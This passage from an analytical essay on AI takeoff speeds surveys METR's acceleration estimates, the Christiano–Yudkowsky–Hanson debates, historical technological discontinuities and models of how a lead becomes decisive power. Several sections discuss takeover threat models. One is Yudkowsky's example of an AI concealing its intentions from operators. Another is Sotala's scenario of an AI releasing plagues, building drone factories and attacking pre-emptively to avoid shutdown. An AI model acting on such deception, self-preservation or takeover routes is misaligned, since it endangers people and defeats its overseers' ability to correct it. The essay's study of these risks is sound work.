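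The internal models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and had the same rate before and after. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from public models alone. The difference matters for forecasts, because progress returns to the old rate after a single jump, whereas a steeper trend adds more every month. But outsiders cannot test the internal models, which are the most useful for telling the two apart.

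Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises two explanations METR offers for the 1.4 figure. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, in which case the lower figure would understate what happened at Anthropic. At 1.1, the bottom of the range, there would be hardly any acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite this spread, but is unsure how well it applies to more complex work.

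METR's overall estimate covers only well-specified tasks, mostly ones with answers that are easy to check. Progress on vaguer work may be slower. METR also says it might be underestimating the acceleration, because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

Better tests may not settle this soon. Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, meaning the best models already score close to the maximum. On 20 November, METR published an assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

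Most of METR's project staff came to believe the estimate of about two, though disagreements remained. Readers cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This calculation assumes that AI contributed nothing to the old pace, although researchers already used some AI tools before October 2025.

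METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause of the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it but would not explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

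Anthropic staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, people using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considers the poll answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual productivity is not the same as the speed of the company's research.

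The two numbers are compatible. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation, labour counts for a third of research input and compute for two-thirds. If compute stays fixed, multiplying labour by 12 raises research input by a factor of 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. That is close to METR's overall estimate, but it only weakly supports the twelvefold figure, because a gain of about fivefold would have the same effect if labour counted for half of research input.

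A lasting acceleration could have other causes. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

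METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out, since companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments. Some of the disagreement may be about accounting. Money spent on running AI researchers buys AI labour, so the same gain could be credited to either spending or AI labour.

Catching up is a weaker explanation for the most recent months. A follower can copy proven methods, but it gains less from this as it approaches the front. Rodriguez describes Anthropic's three internal models as better than any the public has seen, and their scores continue the steeper trend. But rivals have unreleased models too, so Anthropic's position relative to them is uncertain.

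A change of leader can also look like acceleration across an industry. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this effect in revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so combined growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose. Progress in the best AI could likewise speed up if a faster-improving company took the lead, even if no company had changed its own pace.

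Anthropic has also made a commitment that depends on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. The company has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Before reaching that threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In its August risk report, the company said it did not believe its models had reached this point.

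METR thought the public version of Anthropic's August report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" has been crossed.

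METR's central estimates put AI's contribution at a factor of about 1.7, slightly short of a doubling. If the true acceleration were threefold, with the same 80 per cent due to AI, the contribution would be about 2.1. The published evidence therefore doesn't settle whether AI's contribution amounts to a doubling.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report "in the coming weeks" covering Anthropic's own analysis and where the company stood in relation to its safety policy.

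### Test scores and everyday research

Naam's main objection is to the tests themselves. He compares the length of task that models should be able to complete 80 per cent of the time, judging by their test scores, with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. In that work, the tasks that models complete at the same rate would take a person about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to account for unclear or impossible assignments and faults in the AI's tools.

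Estimates based on test scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would need, while a specialist in the field might finish up to ten times sooner. If the full factor of ten applied, the gap would shrink to about three- or fourfold.

A fixed 33-fold gap would not cause a long delay, either. It is about five doublings, which would take 20 months if the length of real tasks doubled every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the test-based trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. A growing gap is a stronger objection than a fixed one, though this evidence covers one company over a few months.

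METR's findings do not answer it, because they concern how fast Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks. Naam's data do not show that METR's estimate is wrong, either. A researcher can save a lot of time by handing over many short tasks and checking the results, even if the AI cannot complete a long project alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people in this way, and that AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Researchers described "signs of life" that might lead to such contributions soon.

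The measured acceleration does not yet confirm the model behind an intelligence explosion, in which AI does all the work and research labour therefore rises in proportion to the quality of AI software. At Anthropic, better AI makes people more productive, but their time and judgement still limit the pace. Even with a very fast assistant, the tasks that still need people hold back the rest, which is the constraint Tadepalli describes.

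### From measurement to forecast

METR's figure of 1.9 is an average over about a year, so it does not show whether the pace rose during that time. If progress ran at a constant 1.9 times the old rate and stays there, the next year will bring another 1.9 years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead climbed steadily from the old rate to 2.8 times that rate, the average would still be 1.9, but another year of the same climb would bring about 3.7 years of progress. Only the second case would be a sign of an accelerating feedback loop, and only if AI caused the climb.

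METR saw no evidence of significant obstacles in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments that might stop further gains within the next 12 months. This finding bears on the objection that a shortage of compute for experiments would stall a software explosion. But METR changed its view of the obstacles several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Even if no serious bottleneck appears within a year, much faster progress could still run into one. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but it does not forecast that this will happen.

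thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's data on automating its own research that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year.

Extending such a curve to full automation means assuming that the last tasks will be as easy to hand over as the first. But the last tasks probably include choosing goals, which Claude is still weak at.

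The share of work that AI leads is also a poor guide to research speed. If Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.33 times as fast. For research to be twice as fast, most of the speedup would have to come from Claude helping with work that people still lead.

Forecasters have revised their estimates in both directions. METR's central estimate is well above the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times that Greenblatt had expected for 2026. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, originally predicted in its fast coding scenario that AI would be able to complete tasks that take several months by late 2026, and more than a year by the end of 2027. Its leaders have since updated those forecasts. Naam calculates that the original version overestimated the length of real-world tasks AI could complete by more than a hundredfold,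 while thezvi thinks progress is several months ahead of the scenario.

Naam and thezvi check different forecasts from the scenario. Naam uses company data to check its forecast of how long AI can work unaided, while thezvi uses METR's estimate to check its forecast of how much AI speeds up research. Research can speed up more than forecast even if AI can't work unaided for as long as forecast, provided people can divide the work into short tasks. To take over the whole research loop, AI would also have to choose those tasks and put the results together, and at Anthropic people still do most of that.

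## Why progress might stay gradual

A feedback loop in AI research could take years to speed up, leaving rivals and governments time to react. Diminishing returns and scarce computing power are two reasons to expect this, but several other arguments for it do not depend on either.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build. If many people are trying and the worse version is almost as good, someone will make it first. Christiano therefore expects AI that is mediocre at improving AI to come before AI that is great at it. Developers would use the mediocre system, so research would already be faster when the great one arrived.

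Progress might stay gradual because competing firms have little reason to pass up the profits from intermediate systems. Christiano, in a passage Yudkowsky quotes in their exchange, imagines a developer who can raise enough money to train an AGI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would almost certainly have paid for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have had six months of "absurd profits".

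Progress can speed up without any sudden jump in capability. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes early coding assistants that speed up research a little, later systems that speed it up more, and nearly human-level ones that do most of the research. Suppose that five years of progress at the human pace separate today's AI from superintelligence, and that AI makes research 1.2 times as fast during the first year's worth of progress, then 1.5, 2, 5 and 20 times as fast during the next four. The five stages would take 10, 8, 6, 2.4 and 0.6 months. If AGI arrived at the start of the fourth stage, superintelligence would follow three months later. That would be a hard takeoff, but two years of visible acceleration would have come before it.

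Christiano's argument therefore gives stronger support for expecting a warning than for expecting a long takeoff. He is not certain of the warning either, since he thinks there is about a one in three chance of a fast takeoff, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

### Abilities that are worth little until they are complete

Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version usually comes first, but denies that it is almost as useful. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" of humans but nowhere near 10 per cent of humans' effect on the world. He also knows of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin, had 95 per cent of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

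Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, which rose abruptly because nothing had selected for it before. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, so they should find the helpful changes early. A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* defends this answer by arguing that culture brings little immediate gain in fitness, so evolution doesn't select for changes that a designer would look for. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise attributes the human leap to causes specific to evolution.

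Yudkowsky argues that human evolution still shows that, for some possible mind designs, a small change brings a very wide range of abilities at once. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet a brain it shaped for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals turned out to be general enough to build nuclear plants. He thinks AI developers could come across such a change too, whatever they were aiming at. One evolutionary case can show that such designs exist, but it gives little evidence about how common they are or whether AI developers will reach one before building many useful weaker systems. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, which criticises Christiano's answer, calls the arguments on this point speculative and reports only a small shift towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

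Self-improvement might also have a threshold. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor in which each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, so the number of neutrons is multiplied by kⁿ after n generations. Over ten thousand generations, a k of 0.999 shrinks the number to about 1/22,000 of its starting value, while a k of 1.001 multiplies it by about 22,000. He notes that the first reactor to sustain a chain reaction had a predecessor that nearly did so, but only an hour earlier.

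Just past such a threshold, though, growth per generation is slow. With k at 1.001, doubling takes about 700 generations. That is quick for neutrons only because their generations are so short, whereas AI generations are much longer, since a training run can take months. With a starting growth rate of 1 a year, the growth equation from earlier blows up after a hundred years if the exponent is 1.01, compared with two years if it is 1.5. A threshold would therefore produce a hard takeoff only if AI went well beyond it in a short time.

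Yudkowsky thinks AI might be mediocre at improving itself for only a month, or even an hour. People went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short on an evolutionary timescale. A laboratory that saw an exciting result could also devote a hundred times as much computing power to it.

Some thresholds depend on an AI's circumstances. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because they might catch it. An AI certain of hiding everything could take suspicious actions. Competition between developers would not smooth out this change in behaviour, because they would notice little in the weaker AI.

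The evidence since 2021 is mixed. Yudkowsky wrote then that nobody had seen a system more general than the pattern-learners of the day but less general than people. Today's models look much more like such a system, since they complete some research tasks that take experts hours or days. They have not immediately led to superintelligence, which favours Christiano. But world output has grown far more slowly than the roughly 19 per cent a year that his test for a "slow" takeoff requires. Yudkowsky also asked what kind of AI would be broad enough to double the world economy in four years without any company being able to build something broader in that time. Christiano's side still has no concrete example of such an AI.

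### Jumps in past technology

Christiano's general claim about invention would be weak if earlier inventions often arrived in jumps. The research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs, in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

They extended each past trend forward and measured how many years early each new result came. Suppose a machine's output had been growing by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in five years, so the result is 95 years early. The researchers counted anything more than ten years early as a discontinuity, and anything at least a hundred years early as a large one. They called a discontinuity "robust" if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to lie plainly outside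 it.

They found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust, and ten events produced all of those.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship | ship size | about 400 |
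| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | explosive energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
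| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

About 32 per cent of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one large, robust discontinuity. This is a loose upper bound for similar technologies, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24 per cent. If only a third of those passed AI Impacts' stricter test, the figure would be 8 per cent.

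Several of the ten events involved a threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes. Katja Grace of AI Impacts explains the 1919 flight this way in *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020). The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes improved steadily in speed and range for years without affecting the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, which then rose about fourfold in one flight when their range reached about 1,600 miles. Grace thinks forecasters could have predicted the similar jump in missile speed if they had tracked rockets separately from aeroplanes.

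On the other hand, jumps were much more common in narrow features of products than in measures of overall performance or value. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The Paris Gun, for example, fired shells about 25 miles into the air, but the shells were small and too inaccurate to target anything smaller than a city. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosive power cheaper, though the evidence on cost is weak. Christiano would expect this pattern because his argument is about overall usefulness, which developers compete hardest to improve.

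Only two of the trends, chess programs' ratings and image recognition, were about AI. Chess ratings between 1984 and 2018 showed no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and neither did image recognition when the neural network AlexNet improved on earlier systems in 2012. The image recognition result is weak evidence because the data covered just a few years. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts finds no convincing argument that progress in AI is more likely to jump than progress in other technologies, but considers the question open.

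The obvious reply is that no technology on the list improves itself, as a telegraph cable does not design the next cable. Yudkowsky adds that people have never been able to read their own source code, copy themselves and experiment on the copies, so there is no close historical precedent.

The steamship *Great Eastern* suggests how self-improvement might change the count of large jumps. It was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, the curve that the growth equation gives when the exponent is above 1, and the ship was only about 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. If AI capability followed a similar curve, a researcher who expected exponential growth could record a large jump where one who expected a hyperbola would see none. Such growth can also stop. On many measures, forty years passed before anyone built a ship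 larger than the *Great Eastern*.

A jump may also mean that faster progress lies ahead. In 15 of the 38 trends, the pace changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of these a sharp change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, even though most technologies progress without jumps.

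### Many improvements from many teams

Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow everyone else, and he debated this with Yudkowsky for several weeks in 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. In Yudkowsky's scenario, one team finds a good enough design, and its AI rewrites itself and soon surpasses the rest of the world. A 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collects the posts.

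Hanson accepted that growth might become very fast, as it had with farming and industry. But those accelerations came from many innovations that people copied, traded and combined, so large parts of the world shared in them. He expected AI to develop in the same way. He thought a mind's ability came mostly from the knowledge and specialised skills it had built up, and much less from a clever overall design. He praised Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense facts into a computer by hand, for its emphasis on knowledge. He expected teams that shared such material to beat a team that worked alone.

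Yudkowsky replied that farming and industry changed what people knew but left the human brain much as it was, while an AI that rewrote itself would improve the system that makes the discoveries. He also doubted that teams could easily trade parts between AI systems with different designs.

Much of the disagreement is about the size of individual improvements. Suppose a leading system combines a hundred improvements, each of which makes it 5 per cent better. If a rival lacks the latest five, the leader's system is only about 28 per cent better (1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28). But if a single improvement makes a system ten times better, a rival that lacks only that one has a tenth of the leader's capability.

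Small improvements can still favour one team if few others know how to combine them. Yudkowsky gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He says that its parts had precedents across the field, but that only DeepMind knew how to put so many of them together. Hanson's argument therefore holds only if know-how also spreads between teams, which depends on secrecy, staff moves and the cost of copying.

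General-purpose language models have confirmed some of what each side expected. Hanson was right that content would matter a lot, because these models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and developers have improved them through many separate changes. Building them also took large companies and years of visible progress, rather than a small team with one decisive insight.

Hanson expected different specialised tools to do different tasks, but a single language model can translate, write software and do mathematics. A developer that improves the underlying model can improve all of these abilities at once, so general design and training methods matter more than he thought. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that Hanson expected the first advanced AIs to be uploaded human brains, a technology that has progressed much more slowly than machine learning.

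Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that events had favoured his side even more than he had expected, since AI was becoming general with simpler methods than he had thought necessary. He also suggested that many abilities seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But the models' shallow, uneven generality did not fit his picture of a compact core of intelligence, and he acknowledged that their training method had opened another route to some abilities. Years of shared progress would not refute his view if self-improvement later took off in one laboratory.

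*AGI is not a milestone* takes the gradual view further than Hanson did, arguing that no capability threshold has special significance and that AGI will have no immediate impact on the world. It notes that some commentators already considered OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI. This is a good argument against treating the label as a turning point, but a weaker one against Yudkowsky's view, in which the turning point is the ability to build better AI, regardless of what people call the system.

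### Experiments, factories and permits

Better reasoning can help a scientist choose which drug to test, but patients still take time to respond to it. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns this observation into a model. Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, describes an agent's power to affect the world as

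competence = IKC + KC + C

In Luuk's formula, I is intelligence, K is the relevant knowledge an agent can reach without new experiments or extra permissions, and C is control, meaning the actions it can carry out with the tools, access and authority it has. Each runs from 0 to 1. The formula's three terms represent discovering something new and using it, following a known procedure, and acting directly without much understanding. If K and C are both 0.1, raising I from 0 to 1 adds only 0.01 to the result, while raising C from 0.1 to 0.2 adds at least 0.1. Luuk chose this form to express the idea that knowledge and control limit intelligence, so the formula is not evidence for that idea.

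The more informative part is a simulation of research. An agent chooses hypotheses from a pool and tests them, and a fraction r of the pool would lead to progress. With probability β, the agent picks the best hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of choosing a productive one is therefore

π = β + (1 − β)r

A more intelligent agent has a higher β, but every agent needs the same time to run a test. One agent's speed advantage over another is its π divided by the other's. For agents with β of 0.9 and 0.1, the advantage is about 1.7 if half the hypotheses are productive and 8.3 if one in a hundred is. The advantage between these two agents cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or nine.

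From this, Luuk derives a dilemma for anyone who predicts rapid physical invention. When good hypotheses were easy to find, the superintelligent agent finished in 12 steps and was only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. When three-quarters of the pool was useless, it was 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary agent wasted so much time. The superintelligent agent still needed 13 steps. If each step took a month, it would need more than a year, and the ordinary agent about eight years. An agent can therefore be much faster than people and still make slow progress. When each test took a hundred times as long, even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital equivalent.

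The ceiling of nine is much less secure than the dilemma, because it depends entirely on the value of β for the ordinary agent, which nobody has measured for human scientists. If β were 0.009 instead of 0.1, the ceiling would be a hundred. Agents in the model also cannot design a quicker test or replace one with a calculation, though real scientists do both. Luuk acknowledges that the simulation leaves out competition between developers, the reuse of earlier results and discovery by reasoning alone, but doubts that reasoning gets far without experiments. For instance, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012.

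Luuk defines a "fast" takeoff as one that takes minutes to a couple of weeks, and a "slow" one as taking months to years. Physical experiments that took six months would rule out a fast takeoff but leave room for a hard one. A developer with many laboratories could also shorten the search by running tests in parallel, though each test would still take as long.

The best reply is that an AI may not need physical experiments to become superintelligent or powerful. Software tests run at computer speed, so AI could improve through better algorithms on existing chips, if there is enough computing power for the experiments. Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception and gives machine-speed financial transfers as an example of harm that could happen faster than any response. Cyberattacks can also exploit flaws in existing systems. Mandatory approvals would slow an AI down even in digital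 work, but only if it cannot get around them. In the digital simulation, approvals cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one from 8.6 to 2.8, because waiting for permission took up more of its time.

Slow institutions could also remove the warning Christiano expects. He thinks today's AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and there will be a stage in between. But if regulation holds back the weaker systems, as Yudkowsky argues, the economy could change slowly for years while laboratories keep building stronger ones.

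### What slows a takeoff and what only smooths it

*On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (Garfinkel, 2020) separates the claim that AGI will emerge suddenly from the claim that an explosion will follow it. Christiano's argument and the AI Impacts study count mainly against sudden emergence, and neither sets a minimum length for a takeoff. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* classifies Christiano's own view as "continuous, but fast".

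Hanson's argument is a reason to doubt that one project will pull away from the rest. It implies a slower takeoff only if the many improvements have to wait for people to make and exchange them, and automated researchers might do both quickly. Diminishing returns, limits on computing power and the argument from the physical world all count against a fast takeoff, but the last applies much more strongly to new drugs, machines and chip factories than to software. Someone who accepts Christiano's argument and expects software to improve without new chips or slow experiments should be prepared for a year or two of obvious acceleration and then a takeoff that lasts months.

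## How a head start becomes a capability gap, and a gap becomes power

The capability gap is how much better the leader's system is than its rivals' at a given moment. A four-month lead can mean a small gap or an enormous one, depending on how fast the systems are improving. Even an enormous gap lets the leader dominate others only if its system can overcome armies, slow factories and rivals who resist.

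### From a lead to a gap

If two developers follow the same curve of progress four months apart, the follower's system is always as good as the leader's was four months earlier. The gap between them therefore equals the leader's improvement over the last four months. If capability doubles every four months, the leader's system stays twice as good. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same four-month lead covers four doublings, and the leader's system is 16 times as good.

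In an intelligence explosion, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the exponent r in the growth equation is 2, capability grows in proportion to 1/(t* − t), where t is the current date and t* is the date at which the leader's curve goes to infinity. The follower's curve goes to infinity four months later. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

(t* + lead − t) / (t* − t) = 1 + lead / (time left before t*)

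For other exponents above 1, the ratio is this expression raised to the power 1/(r − 1). The table shows how many times better the leader's system is when the lead is four months.

| Time left before t* | Steady doubling every four months | r = 2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.1 month (about three days) | 2 | 41 | 1,681 |

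These numbers are only illustrations. Real progress would slow down before t*, and a system that scores 41 times as high on some measure does not give its owner 41 times as much power.

But a gap can become large without capability growing to infinity. In the earlier example, where successive three-month generations multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, a follower one generation behind would have a system half as capable as the leader's after the first generation and 1/256 as capable after the fourth.

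Progress also has to level off eventually, and then the gap closes. If the leader reaches a ceiling on 1 March, a follower on the same curve reaches it on 1 July. The leader has about four months to use its superiority, unless it can slow or stop the follower.

The follower may also copy the leader's systems through theft, leaks or published research. If it can copy each one a month after the leader builds it, the copying delay takes the place of the lead. With r at 2, the ratio is then 1.25 with four months left, 2 with one month left and 11 with three days left. Copying makes the gap much smaller, but the gap still grows if the delay is fixed. To stay within a factor of two, the follower has to keep shortening the delay, to three days by the time three days are left. It also needs the computers to run the copied system and, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025)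 points out, the skill to use and improve it.

### When most ideas are public

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leading AI project could gain the ability to dominate the world even in a soft takeoff, where its advantage seems much smaller than in a hard one. He accepted Christiano's view that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that a single project could gain this ability at 30 per cent or more.

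His argument starts from military history and borrows Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world had been around 1910. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years earlier. If a 30-year lead was enough then, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years should be enough when progress is 10 to 100 times faster.

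A project can build up such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world. In Kokotajlo's simple model, each project makes discoveries and decides whether to publish them or keep them private. It can use all the public discoveries and its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries has the most to work with, so it makes new ones slightly faster than the project behind it, and the gap widens.

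Kokotajlo did not expect leaks to speed up along with research, because the people and institutions that leak would be much the same as today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb. He also did not expect investors to press for quick profits, since DeepMind had lost money for years with its parent company's support. Britain failed to keep its technology at home during the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one company.

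The historical comparison is the weakest part of this argument. An army from 1939 might win its first battles in 1910 but then run out of supplies, because the industry of 1910 could not produce enough fuel, steel and munitions for it. Kokotajlo's example of a soft takeoff also needs a faster pace than he first assumes. The leader's head start narrows to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At his starting assumption of 10 to 100 times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, six months is worth 5 to 50 years, and only the upper part of that range reaches the 30 years he considers decisive.

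Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in calendar time. If every project keeps all its discoveries private, the two developers are like identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The table above shows this situation.

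Now suppose that only 10 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from its own work and the other 90 per cent are public. In the comparison with cars, most of the acceleration comes from a wind that pushes both cars. The leader still gains a little distance, but its lead in time shrinks sharply.

To see why, suppose the leader has 27 ideas that nobody else has and gains 10 more a year, of which 9 are public and 1 is private. A follower that gets only the public ideas gains 9 a year, so it needs three years to gain 27. Then everyone's pace rises tenfold. After a year the leader has 37 private ideas, but the follower now gains 90 ideas a year and needs only about five months to gain 37. At this pace, the leader would need more than two decades to rebuild a three-year lead.

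By Kokotajlo's rule, the leader started with a 3-year lead and needed 30, so it had a tenth of what it needed. After the speed-up it needs 3 years and has about 0.41, or roughly a seventh. That is a slight improvement, but still far from dominance. The 2019 argument reached a different result because it shrank the required lead but not the actual one. A reader of the review suggested that the ability to dominate may depend instead on the lead in ideas. Kokotajlo replied that this might be a better model, and that his link between calendar time and power was a rough guess.

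The correction depends on the share of progress that happens inside the leading project. Kokotajlo still thinks a project that did 30 per cent of all strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably gain a decisive advantage. In a software explosion inside one company, the share could be far higher, because the company's own automated researchers would make most of the discoveries. Its lead in calendar time would then shrink much less, and the capability gap would grow roughly as in the table.

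Economic feedback could also widen a gap during a soft takeoff. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two economies that compete in AI technology, in how widely they use it and in hardware. In one scenario, AI is only as productive as people and does not improve itself, and each advantage would shrink by about a fifth a year without support from the other two. But wide use generates experience that improves the technology, better technology leads to wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Over 20 years, a six-month head start grows into economic dominance. In another scenario, the head start is the same, but feedback is weak and hardware is severely short, and the two economies return to parity.

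Nobody has measured the strength of these feedback effects for AGI, and Sytsma tries values ranging from no effect to a dominant one. The explosive scenarios also depend on a guess about how technology spreads. Sytsma sets the upper limit on how fast a technology gap can widen by itself by assuming that a quarter of the leader's gain in software speed remains an advantage after followers copy what they can. The model shows that a soft takeoff can produce a lasting gap, but it provides little evidence of how likely that is. A follower would also have time to respond over 20 years, and Sytsma finds that acting while the gap is small works much better than acting later.

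### A small edge in the right place

All these calculations treat capability as one quantity. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, Sotala (2016) asks which abilities an AI needs in order to dominate, and how good at each it has to be. A hard takeoff would make an AI vastly better than people at everything, but to dominate, an AI may need only one means of attack that beats the available defences, along with moderate skill at logistics and production. In Sotala's example, an AI releases plagues that overwhelm human society, then uses drone factories it has bought legally to build its own infrastructure.

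Attack may be easier than defence, because defenders have to stop every attack and an attacker has to succeed only once. If so, diminishing returns to intelligence would not give much protection, since the AI would not have to be far above human level to succeed.

The required level of ability also depends on the AI's goals. An AI indifferent to people could use crude, destructive methods, whereas one that wants living people to be happy would need a more careful plan and greater ability. An AI that relies on power stations run by people can't destroy human society and keep running until it has a replacement. But if it expects people to shut it down, it might attack before it is sure it can rebuild. Its dependence on people would shrink as ordinary automation let machines run more of the economy.

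This route is much more useful to an AI acting for itself than to the company or government that built it. Human leaders usually avoid engineered plagues because the disease could spread back to their own population. Sotala's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt that a soft takeoff is safe, but weaker reason to expect the first developer to rule the world.

### Bostrom's case for a single winner

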